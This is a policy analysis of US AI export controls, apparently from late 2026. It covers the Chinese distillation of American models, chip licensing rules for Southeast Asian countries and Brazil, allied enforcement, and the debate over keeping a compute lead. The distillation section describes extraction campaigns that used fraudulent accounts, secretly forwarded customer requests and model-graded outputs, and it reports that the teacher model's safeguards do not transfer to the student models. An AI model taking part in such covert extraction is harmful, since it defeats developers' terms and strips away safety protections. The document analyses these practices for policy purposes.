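A restored entry would matter more if Congress also passed the Remote Access Security Act, because a model whose weights are on the control list could count as a controlled item under that bill. BIS could then argue that it can require licenses for API access, even though the bill's supporters have mostly talked about chips. If Congress doesn't intend that result, it should say so in the bill, because the June order suggests that Commerce will use whatever wording it has.

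## Training rival models on the outputs of US models

A customer of an American model can save its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers commonly distill their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Chinese companies have also distilled Claude, ChatGPT and other American models, often against the developers' terms. This matters for export controls because a company with few advanced chips can give its model capabilities that another developer needed many chips to produce.

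### How distillation works

The developer first collects prompts on subjects where its own model is weak, such as finding bugs in large programs. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then discards the bad replies, which are easy to identify for a math problem with a known answer and much harder for an essay. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, on the remaining prompts and replies.

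During training, the student predicts each reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its error on a reply is

loss = −Σ log p(token | prompt and reply so far)

where p is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. Training changes the student's weights to reduce this loss, which makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written. Replies are more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, so American developers now try to hide it.

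Some Chinese researchers have published their methods. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on these examples. Alibaba researchers described a similar process in April 2025, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

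A teacher model can also grade a student model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a rubric. A student model can learn from such scores by trial and error, without a person grading every answer.

### What a student learns

Reasoning ability transfers well when one model trains on another's outputs, at least on problems with answers that a computer can check. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One copy trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning by DeepSeek's own R1 model, and solved 72.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high school math competition. Another copy learned by trial and error over more than 10,000 training steps and solved 47%. R1, a much larger model, solved 79.8%.

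A student model may need very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained a similar Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's score on the same competition from 27% to 50%. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected gave a score of 53%, or one more problem solved out of 30.

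Both students were already strong models, though. A thousand examples can't have taught Qwen much mathematics. More likely, they taught it to reason at greater length using mathematics it had already learned. Facts are harder to transfer, because even millions of replies contain only a small part of a frontier model's knowledge. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li et al., 2025) found that very small students, with three billion parameters or fewer, often learned more from short, simple reasoning than from a strong teacher's long reasoning.

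Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes the company's own experiments. Models trained on fewer exchanges than Chinese companies had collected made large gains in coding, tool use and reasoning. They also got better at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no scores, so these results are hard to compare with the 2025 experiments.

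Anthropic says Claude's safeguards did not transfer to the models trained on its outputs. That is plausible, since a collection of coding exchanges contains few refusals for a model to copy. A Chinese developer can add safeguards, but it chooses which ones. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to avoid those subjects.

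### Why it can replace some computing power

Training on saved replies takes surprisingly few chips. A common estimate is six operations per token for each weight the model uses. Suppose a developer has 151 million exchanges, the most that Anthropic has attributed to one Chinese company, and each is 2,000 tokens long. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so training it on all 302 billion tokens would take

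6 × 37 billion × 302 billion ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 operations

That is about 2% of the computing power DeepSeek used to train V3. The 758 H100s that a foreign data center can rent to Chinese customers without a license could supply it in about three days.

Distillation saves money by skipping the search for good answers. A frontier developer has its model attempt hard problems millions of times and keeps the successful attempts, so it pays for the failures too. A company that distills the finished model can get a working answer for the price of a query and reuse it as often as it likes.

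Distillation doesn't replace the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and the developer still needs chips to run the finished model for customers. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips and therefore strengthens the case for export controls. The arithmetic only partly supports this, because the distilling itself needs few chips, though building a student model that can make good use of the US model's replies needs a lot of them.

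### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In early 2026, it warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting ChatGPT and other American models, according to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Claude Under Large Scale Distillation Attacks By Chinese AI Labs*. A few weeks later, on February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

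In June, Anthropic told senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts to distill Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the alleged total at 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 26 per account per day. A programmer with a coding assistant could easily exceed that rate, so the totals prove little without evidence of who was behind the accounts and what they asked. In the February cases, Anthropic cited highly repetitive prompts and account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees.

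Anthropic's September report raised the numbers considerably. The table compares its February and September counts.

| Developer | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
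| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the replies for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. If this is true, customers who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their data to an American company. Anthropic says one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

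The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The advisory supports Anthropic's general account, but some of its claims fit poorly with the models' release dates. Its list of models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. It also says Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, although Fable 5 had been available for only a few weeks, with an 18-day interruption, before K3 came out in July.

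China's commerce ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). In July it had said that many American companies distill Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). That is a fair reply to the claim that distillation itself is theft, but a weaker one to the complaint about permission, since some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek with R1, publish their models under licenses that allow distillation. The companies have said less than the ministry. Alibaba, for example, did not answer Reuters' questions about its published research.

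### How much Chinese developers gained

A count of exchanges measures how much a company used a model, and companies use models for many purposes. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to build software for its own AI research, and Moonshot used some replies to serve customers. Even when every exchange becomes a training example, the count is a poor guide to how much the trained model improves, as Muennighoff and colleagues found with their 59,000 examples.

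A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with better engineering and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer, because American developers would like to explain why cheaper rivals are catching up and Chinese developers would like credit for their progress.

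Better evidence comes from what happened when access got harder. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September 2026, according to Parekh, who summarizes reporting by The Information. The following month, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that the gap between the best American and Chinese models, then three to six months, could grow to nine if distillation became impossible. By their estimate, distillation narrows the gap by three to six months. That is a lot in this industry, but Chinese developers would still be less than a year behind without it, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' description of distillation as the core of those developers' work.

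Zhipu planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed part of the delay to better safeguards against distillation. This is only modest evidence that Zhipu depended on the outputs of US models, because large models are often late for other reasons.

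### Why existing law fits badly

Export law does little to restrict distillation because BIS has generally not treated the use of a model through an API as an export. The model's outputs are mostly ordinary text and code that no entry on the control list covers. The weights of the model trained on them aren't covered either, since BIS removed its only control on model weights in November.

Contract law fits better. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing ones, with some exceptions. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on conversations bought from data vendors, and such a buyer may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. An American developer suing a direct customer would still have to prove how much money it lost because of the distillation and then collect damages in China.

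Copyright is even weaker. It protects the way something is written, so a student model that learns to solve problems the way its teacher does hasn't necessarily copied anything protected. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that a work needs a human author to have copyright, so most model outputs have none. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights the company has in the outputs. American developers who defend their own training on other people's books and articles as fair use would struggle to argue that training on text is theft.

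Trade secret law might cover reasoning that a developer tries to conceal, but probably not answers that it sells to the public. The clearest violations involve the stolen card numbers and login credentials that Anthropic describes, since stealing them is a crime whatever the purpose. Lichtenberg (2026) described the February dispute as part of a debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Fraud is much easier to prosecute, but even in a fraud case, a defendant in Hangzhou is unlikely to appear in an American court.

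US Commerce Department officials raised the distillation of US models with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, warning that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting on real theft, but made no concrete commitments.

### What the developers have changed

As of December 2026, developers themselves run most of the working defenses. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of abuse, and bans those who don't. In February it also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because distillers had often exploited them. Those checks fall partly on students and small companies that have done nothing wrong. They also give Anthropic's staff a reason to look closely at customers' activity. The September report describes requests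 from a Chinese state company's engineer and a Russian government contractor in some detail, which may worry lawful foreign customers too.

Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the context that comes before that reasoning. A summary is less useful for training another model, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to find out why Claude got something wrong. The editing limit inconveniences programmers who trim long conversations to save money.

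Parekh reports that Chinese researchers say the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends a similar approach. The system may flag the wrong people, however. If one account in a thousand is distilling and the system wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will degrade the answers of about ten honest customers for every distiller. Unlike banned customers, who can appeal, these customers may never know they are getting subtly worse code.

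The researchers also describe a statistical fingerprint, which a developer can add to a model's text by slightly favoring certain word choices in a pattern that a computer can find but a reader won't notice. Sander and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that a model trained on such text can show detectable traces of it. Fingerprints could give outsiders evidence that a company trained a model on Claude's answers, though they wouldn't show how much the answers helped.

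Developers also share information about suspicious accounts. Anthropic said in February that it was passing technical details to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and the September advisory urged companies to do more of this. Sharing helps when one distiller uses several American models. But it also means competitors exchange data about customers and may all refuse the same one, so they need clear rules on privacy and antitrust. Sharing does little about conversations that distillers buy from third parties. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this much harder to stop than direct use. Some of the sellers may be American. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

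### Entity listings and bills in Congress

The House committee's report recommended penalizing illicit extraction, and *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that the government should put the Chinese labs involved on the Entity List. Zhipu's case suggests that listing them might achieve little, since BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 and Anthropic says the company was distilling Claude 17 months later.

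A listing generally wouldn't restrict a Chinese developer's API access, and Chinese developers already need licenses for advanced AI chips. A listing also wouldn't stop Americans from downloading the developer's published models. It would cut the developer off from other American goods and software, and might scare away business partners. China has threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain its AI models, so a round of listings could hurt American firms more than it hurts the listed companies.

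Hansen also urges Congress to pass H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which had not become law by mid-November. Johnson (2026) reported in October, in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that a separate bipartisan bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for companies on countering distillation. Neither is among the three export control bills that negotiators put into the December defense bill.

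The guidance bill is easier to support, because small developers and resellers lack Anthropic's security staff. A law against distillation would need much more care. The developers' terms bar anyone, including American startups and universities, from using their outputs to build a competing model, and a broad statute could turn those terms into federal law for the benefit of the largest companies. Congress could avoid this by targeting distillation through stolen credentials or false identities, and anyone who knowingly buys the results.

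## What tighter rules ask of allies and third countries

An American developer can cut off a user it suspects of distilling its model without asking another government. But the US government can't act alone against rented or smuggled chips in places like Johor, Osaka or Oslo, because its inspectors have no right to enter the buildings where the chips are kept. The remote access rule therefore depends on help from other governments, and BIS put the most pressure on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

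### The license requirement for five countries

Since November 19, 2026, anyone who sends an advanced AI chip to one of these five countries, or transfers one within them, has needed a license, even if the customer has no connection to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies this by saying that the five "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS reviews applications case by case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

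The evidence of diversion varies by country. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all have companies in the Megaspeed network. Singapore also stands out in Nvidia's accounts, but this is mostly not a sign of diversion. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 figures showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue but used only 1% of the chips. Most of the rest went straight from the factory to other countries. The new requirement depends on where a chip goes, so an order billed to Singapore and delivered to Norway doesn't trigger it.

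Brazil is the exception. TikTok announced a very large data center in the Brazilian state of Ceará in 2025, which may have drawn US officials' attention. But that concern is about who uses the chips, and BIS already had the headquarters test to address it.

BIS exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, as long as whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips reports the transaction. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, says this creates a "two-tier operating environment" in Singapore, where local and other non-US operators need licenses but Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. Garekar also suggests that Sea, the Singapore company that owns the online store Shopee, would benefit from the exemption for recommender systems. But that exemption applies to the remote access requirement, so Sea apparently still needs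 a license to bring chips into Singapore for its own recommender.

The case for the exemption is that US prosecutors can reach an American parent's assets and executives. This is truer of Microsoft than of a small company set up in Texas to own a subsidiary in Johor, and Hao Global, which admitted smuggling $160 million of chips, was a Texas company. BIS will learn from the reports who received exempt chips, but probably only after the sale.

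The exemption's wording may leave another gap. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering American-owned "ultimate consignees or end users". Read literally, the "or" could let an American-owned leasing company receive servers in Malaysia for a local firm to use. BIS presumably didn't intend that and could say so in its next revision.

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips or a lower status in the US export control system. It could also put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving exports. Some of these measures would hurt people with no part in the chip trade. Import restrictions on Malaysia, for example, would hit factories that test and package a good share of the world's semiconductors, many of them for American companies.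 Carrying out the threat would therefore hurt the US as well, and Malaysian officials surely know this.

### The same order at two Malaysian data centers

Tebrau Data and Scioto Cloud are hypothetical companies in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Malaysian investors own Tebrau, and a parent company in Ohio owns Scioto. Each orders 125 servers with a total of 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, for about $50 million. Neither has Chinese owners or customers.

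Scioto's seller checks that the parent is in Ohio, reports the sale to BIS and ships the servers. Tebrau's seller has to apply for a license and explain who owns Tebrau and probably who will use the chips. If Tebrau charged what Tencent pays in Japan, about $80,000 per chip over a three-year contract, each chip would earn about $73 a day. A 90-day wait for BIS would then delay about $6.6 million of revenue, while Tebrau still had to pay for its building and electricity connection.

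Customers may not wait either. A bank in Kuala Lumpur that needs the chips by March will sign with Scioto, which it can do without a license of its own. Malaysian companies can therefore still use American chips, but they lose much of the chance to own them. That matters to a government that wants a domestic AI industry as well as rent paid by foreign companies.

Suppose a Chinese game company then asks each operator for 400 B200s. These have a combined TPP of about 14.4 million, so both operators now need a license under the remote access requirement. Scioto needs one despite its American parent, because BIS exempts buyers with American parents only from the five-country requirement. Scioto also can't avoid the rule by selling its spare servers to Tebrau, since a transfer within Malaysia to a company without an American parent needs a license too.

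Tebrau's best option may be to rent space in its building to Scioto, which would own the chips. Scioto would then be the end user, and the exemption should apply. Tebrau would earn rent instead of the much larger revenue from the computers.

### What Malaysia and Singapore have at stake

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters story. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved data center and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion, or about $30 billion. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that this was 35.2% of all approved investment in the country. The 117 approved data centers have a combined maximum power demand of about 23,500 megawatts.

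That last figure is questionable because it exceeds Peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity demand in 2024 and nearly equals SemiAnalysis's estimate for all data centers in China. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators reserve far more electricity than they need to lock in the price, and may set aside half of it for Chinese clients. The former manager also said that up to half of Southeast Asia's signed future capacity might never be built. This is one unnamed source, but the explanation fits the numbers, and some of the lost capacity would not have been built anyway.

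Shares in MN Holdings, a contractor that builds power connections for data centers, fell as much as 19% on November 17, the day after BIS announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Financing had slowed before the announcement. Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026), published on November 13, cited bankers who said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stalled. The bankers were reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and the prospect of new controls.

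The Malaysian government has been accommodating. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani told data center operators to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction". He also said Malaysia would ask Washington how licensing works and what operators may provide to third parties. After BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies, the trade ministry had its investment agency tell operators not to host them or rent them space. But Johari has resisted suggestions that smuggling is widespread in Malaysia. He said the government had received no evidence that data center tenants had illegally reexported chips, and wanted to see shipping records before accusing anyone.

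Singapore was just as quick to cooperate, but put more emphasis on its reputation. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but can help US officials check how companies there use their chips. He thought Singapore could manage a fall in the transshipment business, and worried more about the chips that Singapore companies and data centers use.

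Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in the Supermicro case (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). If that is accurate, Washington put Singapore on a list of risky countries but was slow to help it catch the people creating the risk.

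American diplomats have since tried to calm things down. On December 1, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's top economic official, said that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access and that Washington wanted Singapore to shape the standard for trusted data centers. He spoke two weeks after Washington put Singapore on the list, according to *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres* (Garekar, 2026). Singapore had joined Pax Silica, Helberg's group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains, a year earlier, but membership evidently didn't exempt it.

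### Where other partners stand

The table compares the five countries with other American partners, for buyers with no parent in a restricted region.

| Destination | License needed because of location | Exemption for American-owned buyers | License needed above 12,000,000 TPP of rentals to restricted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes | Yes, with a report | Yes |
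| Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states | Yes | No general exemption | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of the European Union | No | Not needed | Yes |

The Gulf states have needed licenses since 2023 because BIS worried about their ties to China. An American-owned data center in Malaysia now gets chips more easily than one in Abu Dhabi, even though BIS considers Malaysia unusually risky. One possible reason is that Washington has used Gulf licenses as leverage in negotiations and doesn't want to give that up.

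Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU keep much freer access to chips than Malaysia, where a locally owned company needs a license to buy even a single server. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and Korean companies, and none of those sales requires a license solely because the chips are going to South Korea. But the remote access requirement still covers these allies' data centers, including those of the Japanese operator that serves Tencent. The tighter rules on making chips for Chinese designers also apply to Taiwan and South Korea.

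### Earlier ways of combining access with control

The Biden administration tried to settle all this with one worldwide system, the AI Diffusion Rule. The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten EU members, would have formed a top tier with almost unrestricted access. China and the other arms-embargoed countries would have stayed largely shut out. Most other countries, including all five that BIS singled out in 2026, would have been in a middle tier with a limit on how many chips each could receive.

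The basic limit was 790 million TPP per country from 2025 through 2027. At 15,830 TPP each, that is about 50,000 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900

The country limit was equal to only about 22,000 B200s, so newer chips would have used it up much sooner. Companies could exceed it if BIS approved them as "validated end users". An approved company based in a top-tier country could build in much of the world, provided it kept at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle tier could get approval too, for up to about 320,000 H100s in each country by the end of 2027. The White House offered to double the basic limit for governments that aligned their controls with those of the US.

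The rule was a serious attempt to keep most frontier AI computing in friendly countries, but it also treated more than a hundred countries as second-class partners. The EU objected that BIS had split its single market by putting Poland, Portugal and Greece in the middle tier and Germany and Spain in the top one. Microsoft, which otherwise supported security requirements, argued that middle-tier customers would turn to China if they couldn't count on American supply. Nvidia and Oracle attacked the whole scheme. Trump's BIS made much the same diplomatic argument when it dropped the rule in May 2025. Eighteen months later it created a smaller second tier, with no published limit but also no guaranteed allowance.

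The validated end-user program for data centers is older and, for companies such as Tebrau, more useful. BIS created it in October 2024, building on a 2007 program for other goods. An operator applies once, disclosing its owners, customers and security measures, and agrees to inspections and regular reporting. American agencies review the application together and may ask the host government for assurances. If they approve, the operator can receive chips without a separate license for every order. BIS had little time to use the program in that form because three months later the Diffusion Rule replaced it with the two company categories.

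The Trump administration has preferred deals with individual governments. Under a framework from May 2025, the United Arab Emirates could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42. At that rate, the country would receive the Diffusion Rule's basic three-year allowance of B200s in 16 days. Approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to receive up to 35,000 top Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions.

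Such deals can fit a country's circumstances, and they give Washington something to bargain with. But outsiders can't easily check whether security or investment in the United States decided the terms, and a small country with nothing to offer will wait a long time for one. Malaysia ended up on the list despite signing a trade agreement with Washington in October 2025 that included promises on export controls.

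Trump also ordered the Commerce Department in July 2025 to set up a program to promote American AI exports. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data center equipment, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The program doesn't waive export controls, so a package for a Malaysian-owned data center would still need a chip license. One part of the Commerce Department could therefore be promoting servers to Tebrau while another part decides whether to license the sale.

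### Whether strict terms push partners toward Chinese suppliers

Microsoft's warning about China has become the standard objection to rules like these. That objection is currently weak for the most advanced chips, because Huawei has few to spare for foreign buyers.

Malaysia briefly tested the idea in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would run 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend processors as part of a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. Even the original plan was small. If the chips were 910Bs, all 3,000 together would have had roughly the 8-bit speed of 1,000 H100s. BIS had also just warned that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology and no license. An operator that buys Huawei chips to avoid the trouble of getting an American license may therefore take on a greater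 legal risk.

Otherwise, Tebrau would most likely lose customers to Scioto. That may annoy Malaysian politicians, but it would keep the work on American chips under American control, which is roughly what the US government wants.

The objection is stronger for companies whose business depends on Chinese tenants. According to EconoTimes, Greg Poling of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, that balancing between the two countries would become "progressively harder" until companies were "forced to make a decision". If ByteDance already fills half of an operator's buildings, the operator may well choose ByteDance and ask it to bring whatever chips it can. EconoTimes points out that the rule's text doesn't force most companies to choose, since it only licenses particular shipments and uses. But operators are asked to explain their Chinese customers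 when they apply for a license, and many will find it simpler to serve either no Chinese customers or only Chinese customers.

The objection also grows stronger over time. Data centers last for decades, and a government that has had its supply cut once will want a second supplier when one exists. If Huawei has chips to spare in 2030, the countries on this year's list would be obvious customers. BIS can reduce that risk by approving ordinary applications quickly. A Malaysian hospital chain, for example, would have much less reason to turn to Huawei if its license took three weeks rather than six months.

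### Whether the traffic moves elsewhere

A second objection is that rules on a few countries only move the traffic to others. This is mostly true of smuggling but generally not of large rentals.

Smugglers can relocate easily. They need a buyer with a plausible name, a warehouse and a freight company, and none of these has to be in Johor. A front company in Osaka can buy 1,000 B200s without a license if it hides its Chinese owners and customers, while one in Kuala Lumpur now needs a license from BIS. Pilz expects smugglers to move in response, and they may have done so before. The largest known diversion cases since BIS began requiring licenses for the Gulf have involved Southeast Asia. These cases don't prove that the Gulf rule pushed smuggling there, since Johor's data center industry was booming anyway, thanks partly to cheap land and Singapore's earlier pause on new data centers.

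Smugglers who move to another country still lose trusted partners, and Japanese or German customs officers may be harder to fool. If that country's server exports to China suddenly rose by a few billion dollars, the increase would be hard to miss in trade figures, and BIS could then add the country to the list. Smugglers have good reason to prefer Japan to Cambodia, because adding Japan would cause a diplomatic crisis while adding Cambodia would be easy.

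Large rentals are different because the remote access requirement applies everywhere outside the United States, so Tencent gains nothing by moving a contract for 15,000 B200s from Malaysia to Japan. The five-country list does not affect its remaining options, such as renting in the United States. The list mainly adds a check on who is buying, and its value depends on whether BIS's small licensing staff can tell a real Malaysian cloud company from a fake one.

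### What partners would have to enact

BIS can stop Nvidia from shipping chips to Johor, but only the Malaysian government can search a warehouse there or make a landlord name its tenants. For the controls to work well abroad, partner governments would need the power to license advanced chips leaving or passing through their territory, require data centers to report their chips and large tenants, inspect those data centers without warning, and share what they find with BIS.

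Of the five countries, Malaysia has gone furthest on the first request. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through it. In November the trade ministry was still checking whether Speedmatrix, a company linked to Megaspeed, had lawfully reexported chips it had imported, so the permits hadn't given officials an ongoing record of the chips' locations. The permits also don't cover a chip that stays in Johor while a company in Hangzhou uses it remotely. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that the government is considering a law to fill some of that gap.

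Singapore relies more on its existing laws. Its police and customs service investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers. This approach works when someone lies on a form, but it wouldn't help against a company that truthfully declares its servers and then rents them to a Chinese AI lab, because that breaks no Singapore law.

Richer partners also regulate exports of goods. Taiwan added Huawei and China's largest chipmaker to its own list of controlled customers in June 2025, and the EU added advanced computing chips to its list of dual-use exports that September. Japan and South Korea have export control laws that can cover such chips. These laws generally cover goods, software and technical data that cross borders, as US law did until November, so renting out a server in Tokyo or Frankfurt ordinarily falls outside them.

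The power to require reports from data centers is the most useful one for partners to add, and the easiest to defend at home. A government can use the same reports to plan its electricity grid, collect taxes and find out who really owns the buildings it subsidizes. Washington should offer something in return. BIS could treat locally owned operators in any country that requires these reports as candidates for validated status, so that Tebrau goes through one thorough review and then buys chips about as easily as Scioto. This would give the Singapore standard for trusted data centers that Helberg has talked about a practical benefit for companies ordering chips.

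## What tighter rules cost US companies and do to Chinese AI

Getting Malaysia to inspect its data centers is worth the effort only if keeping computing power from Chinese companies benefits the United States. That depends mostly on how much a lead in computing power will matter once AI systems do most of the work of building AI, and on how soon China can make enough good chips of its own.

### The case for the largest possible lead

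Frontier labs already use their models to write code and improve how their chips run. The extreme version is recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor without human help. Rhodium Group, whose December report compares the two camps, thinks this isn't possible yet but may be getting close.

A lab that reached that point could turn chips into research almost directly. Each copy of the model would do a researcher's work and need chips to run on, and its experiments would need many more. A country with ten times the chips could run ten times the copies, and their discoveries would speed up later research. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) predicted such a "self-reinforcing cycle." Progress wouldn't be ten times faster, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, but even a modest speedup would compound.

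People who expect this want Washington to use its lead while it has one. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that tighter chip controls could widen a narrow American lead in models to 12 to 24 months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy; the other half is building more computing power at home and with partners.

Anthropic also wants a large lead so that American labs, including itself, can slow down without falling behind. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. DeepSeek's researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at three to six months. By that estimate, one or two 90-day waits would use up the lead. A government that wanted such waits would need either a bigger lead or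 China's agreement to wait too.

The hardware lead is large, but it has not yet produced a comparable lead in models. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compared China with the G7 countries and their partners in August, and rated the G7 group dominant in semiconductors and cloud services but the two sides at parity in AI models. Lawfare published a blunter objection to the chip controls, that three years of them opened no durable gap and may have sped up the loss of the American lead.

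Supporters can reasonably answer that nobody has tried strict controls yet. Nearly half of China's AI computing power in 2026 came from rentals abroad and smuggled chips, and Chinese developers also trained on American models' outputs. But because strict controls have no record, the case for them rests on a forecast. Anthropic, which recommends strict controls, would also gain from them because it competes with cheap Chinese models.

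### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most of the chips in question, thinks the United States gains more by supplying the world than by withholding chips. His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), sets out three principles: the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology; the United States should get the most advanced chips first and be able to get more of them than any other country; and open models matter because they let researchers examine and improve AI.

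The first principle depends on habits that are hard to change. Engineers who build models on Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's software, find its faults and write tools for it, which makes the chips more useful to the next customer. If they have to use Huawei's chips instead, Huawei gets the same free help. Before the controls, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to accept slower Chinese chips with worse software. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls bought time but also produced a parallel industry that doesn't depend on the West. Chinese developers may also have learned to do more with less computing power. An expert told the German broadcaster DW that the curbs had forced them to be "more creative and efficient".

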